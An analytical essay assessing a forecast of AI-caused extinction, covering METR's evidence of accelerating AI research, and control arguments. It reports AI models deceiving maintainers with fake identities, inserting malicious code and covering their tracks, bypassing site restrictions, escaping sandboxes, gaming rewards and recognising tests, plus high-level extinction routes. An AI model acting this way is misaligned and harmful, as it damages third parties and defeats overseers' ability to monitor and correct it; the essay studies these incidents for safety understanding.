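Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Different ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is unclear how far this applies to messier work.

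METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, and other changes would have added the last 0.2. METR had no decisive evidence for that split, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. AI systems had not yet carried out any major model-training task independently, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

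Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Earlier, in the public version of an August report, Anthropic described the boost to its research from AI as large but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

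The speed-up was larger than some well-informed people had expected. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before Anthropic announced Mythos, had estimated a speed-up of about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic, but only for research engineering.

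Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made this argument in a long-running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), after METR's assessment came out. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's scores made a similar jump about a year later. If AI were speeding up its own development, one might expect the leading company to have sped up twice, but each company seems to have sped up once.

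Reinforcement learning clearly mattered in 2024. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capabilities and found that progress sped up on three of them around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth was a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

METR's account overlaps with nostalgebraist's, since METR also thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. The two accounts differ on what should happen next. A one-off gain from reinforcement learning would leave Anthropic improving at a new, steady rate, whereas strong enough feedback would make the rate keep rising. One year of data is not enough to distinguish between these.

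### The loss curves

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which was not used to train them. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

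Loss is a logarithm, so these numbers are easier to understand as probabilities. The probability that OpenAI's newest model typically gave to the correct next fragment of code grew by about 2% a year before February and about 17% a year afterwards.

The sevenfold figure is so large partly because the first line is almost flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, but through reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't capture. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Other ways of fitting the lines give ratios from about 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till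 glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Mowshowitz also reports some doubts about the data. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so uncorrected figures could hide real progress and make the early years look flatter than they were. The test sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. The change to text splitting, made in 2024, also can't easily explain a bend in the curve in 2026.

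Even if the bend is real, it doesn't show what caused it. *gw's Shortform* suggests that OpenAI was recovering from its own failures. The company had struggled for two years to make larger pretraining runs work, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used chips it couldn't use before, and loss would have dropped quickly without any help from AI. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot against training compute, which would show how much of the drop came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods.

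Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, the day before the BBC published Tallinn's interview. Kaplan and Pachocki were debating whether companies should use loss to limit themselves. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This supports the idea that OpenAI's sharp bend was partly a recovery. But Anthropic hadn't stalled and seems to have sped up too, which suggests that OpenAI's troubles don't fully explain the speedup. The two companies tested their models on different text, so their losses can't be compared directly.

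Two broader measures of capability, the Epoch index and METR's own index, show no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. A model could improve a lot at this while its loss hardly changed, or the reverse. The loss curves are therefore good evidence that pretraining has not run out of improvements, but poor evidence that AI caused the speedup.

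There is some reason to think AI could speed up pretraining. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Greenblatt has observed that much of this data work consisted of trying something and measuring the result, which automated researchers should be able to do. The largest model in the study was trained with 10^19 operations, far fewer than a frontier model, and Patel and Han warn that careful selection of data may matter less at larger scales. They also warn that progress could stall if companies run short of new text and can't replace it with AI-generated text.

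### The case for a slower loop

Erdil, who expects automation to take much longer than Tallinn does, has long argued that researchers overrate clever ideas as a source of AI progress. Algorithms have improved while the computing power available for experiments has grown, and it is hard to know how many of those improvements anyone would have found without the extra computing power. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, the researchers would soon be waiting for computing power to run their experiments. In a November 2026 debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave 2040 as the median date for full automation.

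Anthropic takes a milder version of this argument seriously. In its June report, it says that the trend could flatten because of a shortage of chips or electricity, or because more computing power and data turn out not to produce good research judgement. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, since progress has not slowed in any of the capabilities it measures. It also argues that even if Claude never develops good judgement, Claude is already good at the work that produces most progress: scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

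If Erdil is right, AI does help to build AI, and Anthropic's researchers may well stay twice as productive, but they will not become 4 and then 8 times as productive unless the supply of chips grows to match. METR's assessment counts somewhat against this view, because Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in its training compute. But Anthropic's computing power was still growing throughout the period, so nobody has yet seen how well AI can speed up its own development on a fixed supply of chips.

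## Whether more capable AI would escape human control

Tallinn's second claim is that AI development will outrun people's ability to control it. Events in 2026 give this some support. AI models attacked real people and companies during tests, and some attacks went unnoticed for days or months. But people could still stop the models once they noticed, so this was not the loss of control Tallinn fears.

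Others who share Tallinn's worry have set out the argument in detail, and each part of it could turn out to be wrong.

### The argument for loss of control

Training strengthens whatever earns high scores, so developers don't choose a model's aims directly. If the grader never makes a mistake, a model that does what its user intends will score as well as one that does whatever satisfies the grader. If the grader makes mistakes, the second model can score higher.

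Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an example from February. During reinforcement learning, Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one, a habit it had carried over from tasks that did. It also added excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. This part of the argument would fail if training reliably produced the aims developers intended, or if researchers could read a model's aims from its internal workings, which they can't yet do with much confidence.

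Developers also test their models, but a test only samples what a model will do. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. A developer who tries it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it a million tasks, it will do the dangerous thing about 100 times. A bigger test would help only if its tasks resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way in both. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the existing tests.

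More capable models can also find more ways around a restriction. A weak model stays inside a sealed test environment, whatever its aims, because it can't find a way out. By July 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from such an environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Restrictions could still hold if defences improved as fast as models did, which is possible because developers can use their own models to find and repair weaknesses first. Anthropic already does this.

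Finally, as AI does more of the development, people check less of it. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them. When Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts for security incidents, it used an automated scan to pick out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each of the 481 million would need about 4,000 working years. Fewer human checks would not matter much if automated checkers were reliable and did not share the weaknesses of the models they were checking. A company can also slow down to let its reviewers catch up, as Anthropic did in April when it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month.

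People would stay in control if training reliably gave models good aims, if tests caught every model with bad aims, or if no model could get around its restrictions. Automating AI development makes all three harder.

### The attack on a software project

The best-documented failure happened at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks over 122 runs. In ten of those runs, a model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35.

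In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, which could have exposed anyone who used the software. It researched the project's maintainers, proposed a change to the code, and created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. A maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

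The test differed from ordinary use. UK AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Nobody had told the models not to deceive people or not to use the open internet for the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but this can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs a model misbehaved despite having the instructions it needed.

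UK AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. That counts against calling the episode a loss of control, but the actions had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the test itself. UK AISI also admitted that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant.

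### What the replays found

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at UK AISI by replaying the incident without internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

A model working on a long task periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. Then they let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns while another program generated realistic responses to its actions. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 whether attacking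 the maintainer would cause harm and whether the exercise allowed the attack.

With about four or more added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 added facts. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

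So ignorance of the facts can't fully explain the behaviour. Mythos 5 could work out that the attack was wrong when asked, but it often didn't use that knowledge during difficult tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long tasks. They could not check this without details of how Anthropic had trained the model.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. Depending on the model tested, 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

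Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models, all made by Anthropic.

The replays have a weakness that is hard to remove, because they really were simulations. A model that concluded its targets were simulated was right, regardless of what was in its progress summary. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons because it recognised the simulation too often. A warning in a progress summary may also influence a model less than an instruction from its user. But the original attack took place on the real internet, so the replays can't be dismissed as models going along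 with a harmless simulation.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own four earlier incidents. An outside company had built the tests and told Claude that it had no internet access, but had left the connection open by mistake. In July, Anthropic said the three incidents it then knew about were closer to operational failures, mostly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them individual pieces of evidence from the Mythos 5 incident without the preceding task.

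Those incidents also did more damage than the one at UK AISI. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded the company's user data and deleted records. The fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

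### Unintended actions on real websites

Models in hacking exercises are told to attack something, so their behavior there may provide little evidence of how they behave otherwise. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers a wider range of situations, including the company's own use of Claude.

Anthropic described four kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It had also worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites involved. In one case that Fortune reported, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders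 a false tip, which was marked as spam.

Anthropic said these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier incidents. That seems fair, since many of them resemble shortcuts a careless employee might take. The cases matter to Tallinn's claim because restrictions are one of the main ways people control AI, and Claude sometimes treated a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for all its internal evaluations.

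### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In August, Anthropic rated the chance that misalignment in its models would lead to a catastrophe as "low", up from "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR, the non-profit that later measured the speed-up in Anthropic's research, reviewed that assessment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right about its models as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

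The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume, based on examples missing from the public version.

The structure of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) helps explain their doubts. Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe, undetected misalignment across all kinds of situations. It based this on four lines of evidence, each of which supported only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all depend on the same assumption. Anthropic listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. If they do, both its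 experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones are less reassuring.

METR's reason for agreeing also means that the low rating will not hold indefinitely. Put simply, the risk is the chance that a model would try to do something catastrophic multiplied by the chance that it would succeed. If, for illustration, the chance of trying is 10% and the chance of success is 0.1%, the risk is 0.01%. If later models are no better aligned but succeed 10% of the time, the risk rises to 1%, a hundred times higher. Capabilities are growing quickly, so a judgement based on what models could do in July needs frequent updating.

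The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts published in February, similarly concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely this was to happen. These findings support Tallinn's view that the danger deserves attention, but not the confidence of his forecast. The report came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so its description of current systems is out of date.

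### Whether ordinary engineering is enough

A reasonable person could see all this as a series of engineering mistakes. People had switched off the safeguards, left internet connections open and given models tasks that looked impossible. In the four incidents that Anthropic examined in September, the models pursued their assigned exercises. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempts to evade oversight and no goals beyond the task. It believes none of the four would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended.

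Anthropic also has some idea of what causes this behaviour. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before that training nor several of Anthropic's public models did anything as severe. If flawed tasks are a major cause of the behaviour, fixing them should greatly reduce it. During its freeze in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training tasks for various problems and put them back only after fixing them.

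Newer models seem to behave better. In Anthropic's reconstruction of a misconfigured hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In UK AISI's replays, Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. Anthropic also found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

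This is the best case against Tallinn's second claim. It explains the incidents of 2026 fairly well but is less convincing as a prediction. Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5 may have done better partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment. That good behaviour might not carry over to real use. Anthropic looked for the root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but did not find a definitive one, although extra alignment training reduced the problem.

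A lower failure rate also doesn't guarantee fewer failures. Even with a drop from 80% to 30%, the total number of failures goes up if companies run more than about 2.7 times as many agents in similar situations. Each failure could also be more serious, because the agents are more capable.

Anthropic's engineering has not always been reliable either. Reviewers sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training too long. Some training runs also accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning, which could teach it to hide what it is doing. In August, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. One of its newer monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because it accepted Mythos 5's own account of the situation, though Anthropic's live monitors did catch the behaviour in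 tests.

These are all fixable problems, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them. How worrying they are depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that if AI safety mainly requires excellent operations and people who care, Anthropic could probably manage it. If it requires much more than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for every company.

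The incidents can't settle that disagreement, because in all of them people were able to investigate afterwards and make repairs. Anthropic, for example, added a test that combines mixed signs of whether the setting is simulated or real with a task that has no permitted solution. Its tests before release had never combined the two. Developers can learn from failures like this as long as they can still shut down or retrain the model that failed. Tallinn's second claim would come true only if a model became able to prevent shutdown and retraining before developers had learned to give it aims they could trust.

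## Whether loss of control would lead to extinction

Tallinn's third claim depends on how losing control of AI would kill people, and he offered an explanation in April. Extinction is physically possible by the route he described or by the faster one that some of his allies expect. But both routes require machines that can keep running without people, and those machines would have to multiply extraordinarily fast for extinction to follow within a few years.

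### AI that no longer needs people

On Manifold, Tallinn built his argument around self-sustaining AI, his term for AI that can maintain and extend its own infrastructure without human help. He thinks people can still switch AI off only because it can't yet do the work that keeps it running. Once it can, he expects switching it off to be about as hard as stopping COVID, which is still spreading.

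Tallinn expects ordinary business decisions to remove people from that work. In his scenario, competition pushes an AI company to automate one job after another, up to the chief executive's, until it has no staff, and development never pauses. Robots build the data centres and machines guard them in place of police and soldiers, so people can no longer stop new ones from being built. The economy shifts to serving AI. Data centres outcompete farms for land, and people "perhaps just starve". He thinks this could reinforce itself, because the economy serves people less as more of them lose their jobs.

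He said he chose this story because it is fairly easy to understand, and he doesn't think events are likely to follow it closely. Every added detail makes a scenario less likely, he said. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only about a 33% chance of happening.

Having other routes helps Tallinn's case. He allowed for "shortcuts", events outside the economy that make AI self-sustaining, much as a virus spreads without an economy. Three independent routes with a 20% chance each would give a 49% chance that at least one happens. But the routes aren't independent, because they all require AI that can function without people. If such AI is 20 years away, every route will take at least 20 years.

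### Losing out slowly

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worked out the slow route in much more detail. They began with why economies and governments serve people at all. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies grow coffee and make medicine because people can pay for them, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work. Governments need people as taxpayers and soldiers, so they have a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. Governments that live on oil revenue need taxpayers less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and provided most of the tax revenue, every government could be in the same position.

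This could happen without any AI rebelling. Each system could do exactly what its owner asks while companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. So even if developers fixed every failure of control that came to light in 2026, it could still happen slowly.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now, thanks to shares or state payments, but have less and less say in what happens. Under absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs, because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy and suppliers stop making things that only people use. Wages would be a poor warning sign, because in their simple model wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse before automation is complete.

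Only absolute disempowerment could end in extinction, and it would have to reach everyone, including people who grow their own food or own shares in AI companies. Governments could also step in. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the same path, from losing jobs to being unable to afford to survive, and concludes that much of the remedy is meeting people's needs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people who live on state payments have little influence over the state. That is a good reason to worry about power, but people wouldn't starve while the government kept paying for their food, even if they couldn't vote it out.

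Competition for farmland would also take a long time to develop. The world has about 16 million square kilometres of cropland. Solar farms produce around 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so covering a tenth of that cropland with them would supply 16 terawatts, more than four times the world's present electricity supply. If data centres used 3% of today's supply and doubled their consumption every year, they would take more than seven years to reach 16 terawatts, and even then farmers would still have nine-tenths of their cropland.

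Hunger could come sooner, because people starve when they can't afford food, even if there is plenty of it. But for that to kill everyone, incomes would have to collapse worldwide, with no government able to respond.

### Whether people would let it happen

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change. That would give people time to adapt.

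Jedlička (2026) makes a related criticism of *Gradual Disempowerment* in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that Kulveit and colleagues describe many kinds of feedback that make the problem worse but none that would slow it down. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people usually resist when they are losing their livelihoods. But Jedlička also warns that fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the AI arrives.

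Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance. They think any company or country that held back would lose out to competitors, and that companies would spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. Governments might use AI to predict and prevent protests. Whether this answers Jedlička depends on whether mass unemployment arrives while people still staff the police and the army. Protesters would have a good chance of forcing a change then, but a much worse one if machines already did that work.

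The slow route to extinction lends little support to Tallinn's forecast. To kill everyone within a few years, the process would probably have to move so fast that people would notice it and could resist. His timeline therefore depends mostly on a faster route, in which people don't see the danger until it is too late to respond.

### The fast route

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays first persuaded Tallinn, and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that loss of control would lead quickly to extinction. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* summarises their view as being that nobody really knows how to align advanced AI, so everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's.

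On this view, an AI could cause human extinction without hating anyone. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, points out that people have no special love of copper or silage but produce both to get things they do want. Similarly, an AI with purely digital aims would still have a use for matter and energy, to build and run computers. People use a lot of both, and they might also try to switch the AI off.

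This explains why a superintelligence might compete with people, but doesn't show that it would leave them nothing. Eight billion people need about 0.8 terawatts of food energy, while sunlight brings roughly 100,000 terawatts to the Earth's surface. Even a slight preference for human survival in the AI might be enough to save them. Yudkowsky's side can reply that training would have to produce that preference, and that people could die as a side effect of industry that overheats or poisons the planet. Tallinn made a similar point in April with a comparison to the species that humans have driven extinct. The disagreement is about whether imperfect training would give an AI aims that are partly humane or not humane at all, and nobody has been able to test that on a superintelligence.

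Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues described how a fast route to extinction might unfold in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that Tallinn told Manifold he had supported. They called it one of many possible futures and wrote two endings. In the "race" ending, the US government uses a superintelligent AI to build robots as fast as possible, without realising that the AI is deceiving it. By 2029, according to chapters quoted by Bmann Consulting, people live on a luxurious basic income and trust AI more with every week that passes without treachery. In 2030, once there are enough robots, the AI takes over by releasing a biological weapon that kills everyone.

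In "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the AI kills people quickly, but only after spending years helping to build robots. They were right to include that delay, since an AI that killed the people running its power stations before robots could replace them would soon lose its electricity.

*My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that defences would improve too. In the scenario, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by January 2029, so it would be odd if people in 2030 had no wearable device that could make and inject a treatment for a new infection. This is a good objection to a story in which only the attacker makes progress, but the device would protect people only if the hostile AI didn't control it, and in the scenario people have given that AI control of almost everything. The device also wouldn't help against other weapons in *AI 2027*, such as mosquito-sized drones.

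### How hard it is to kill everyone

A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists as unsettled whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied the narrower question of whether an AI could kill every human if it tried.

Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this by considering whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. The collapse of civilisation alone would not have disproved the hypothesis.

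Nuclear weapons were the method least likely to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

Disease was more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A pathogen would have to kill 99.99995% of the world's 8.2 billion people to leave only 4,000. The team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly. But some communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would need another way to reach them.

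Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, since people could move towards the poles. But other greenhouse gases are far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The AI would have to organise their production without international monitors noticing.

The Sociable reported that the study found AI currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. That is a fair description of current AI, but the team's conclusion was less reassuring than its initial hypothesis. It found two methods that could work, although both would be immensely difficult.

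According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people

He thinks the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. Mythos 5's fake identities in the UK AISI test were a crude version of the third, but AI is still a long way from the fourth. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) adds that AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods and resisting shutdown.

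The study is less useful as a test of Tallinn's argument because it requires the AI to aim at extinction. In his April story, people starve because the economy no longer serves them, and nobody has to want them dead. RAND also considered only dangers that people already understand, while Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI that could invent new ones.

Robots would make extinction easier by reaching isolated survivors and by keeping the power on after human workers had died. People may well build those robots for their own purposes. RAND warns in a separate paper on robotics that millions of robots could be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

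### Who would run the power stations

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone close to Tallinn's self-sustaining AI. It would be reached when a population of AI systems could survive and grow indefinitely without people. Those systems would have to run their own mines, chip factories and power stations, and repair whatever broke. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when that might happen. Cotra thought it more likely than not within 10 years. Lee, who has written about robotics for years, gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate was 50 years.

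Lee mainly argues that physical things take longer than people expect. Six years earlier he had watched small wheeled robots deliver lunches on a university campus. They worked well and needed no major breakthrough, but they are still not common. Humanoid robots are much harder to build. They have nothing like the human hand, with its many touch sensors, and they wear out. People can work for decades and heal from small cuts, but a robot that has to go back to the factory every week isn't worth buying.

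Know-how is another obstacle. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories, because so much of what those workers know is not written down.

Cotra replied that the robots' main weakness is probably their software, which is the part AI can improve fastest. Chips are scarce, so companies have a strong reason to train AI on what chip workers know, and a more intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error. The machines also don't all need to look like people. *The AI industrial explosion* points out that people already operate factories and perform surgery remotely, and an AI with suitable equipment could do the same.

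Some arithmetic shows how much this matters for Tallinn's deadline. Cotra believed manufacturers were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, though Cotra and Lee agreed these were not yet very useful. The table shows how many years it would take to reach different totals if manufacturers built 10,000 useful ones in the first year and none wore out.

| Robots needed | Output doubles each year | Output quadruples each year | Output grows tenfold each year |
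|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 million | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 million | 14 | 8 | 5 |

Lee thinks replacing human labour would take between 100 million and a billion robots. Making even 100 million within five years would require output to grow tenfold every year, starting now, with a robot that doesn't yet exist. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), Kokotajlo and colleagues draw on the Second World War, when the United States went from building no bombers to one an hour in three years. That was impressively fast, but one an hour is fewer than 9,000 a year. A hundred million robots is more than 10,000 times that number, though a robot is much smaller than a bomber.

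Superintelligent AI might find ways to build factories faster. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that industrial growth could eventually become extremely fast, but that it will start later than the explosive growth in AI's intelligence and be slower at first. In the first stage of this industrial growth, AI would raise output by telling human workers what to do.

An AI might also not need robots. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he suspects it would take decades. There is little research on the question. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says that almost nobody is trying to estimate how long advanced AI would need to develop new physical technologies. This is the biggest gap in the case against Tallinn's deadline, because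 the table is irrelevant if such machines are possible and an AI could design them quickly.

### What could happen within a few years

Axios notes that some people use AI "doom" to mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, as well as extinction. Extinction is the hardest of these to bring about. A disaster that killed 99% of people would be by far the worst in history, but about 80 million people would survive.

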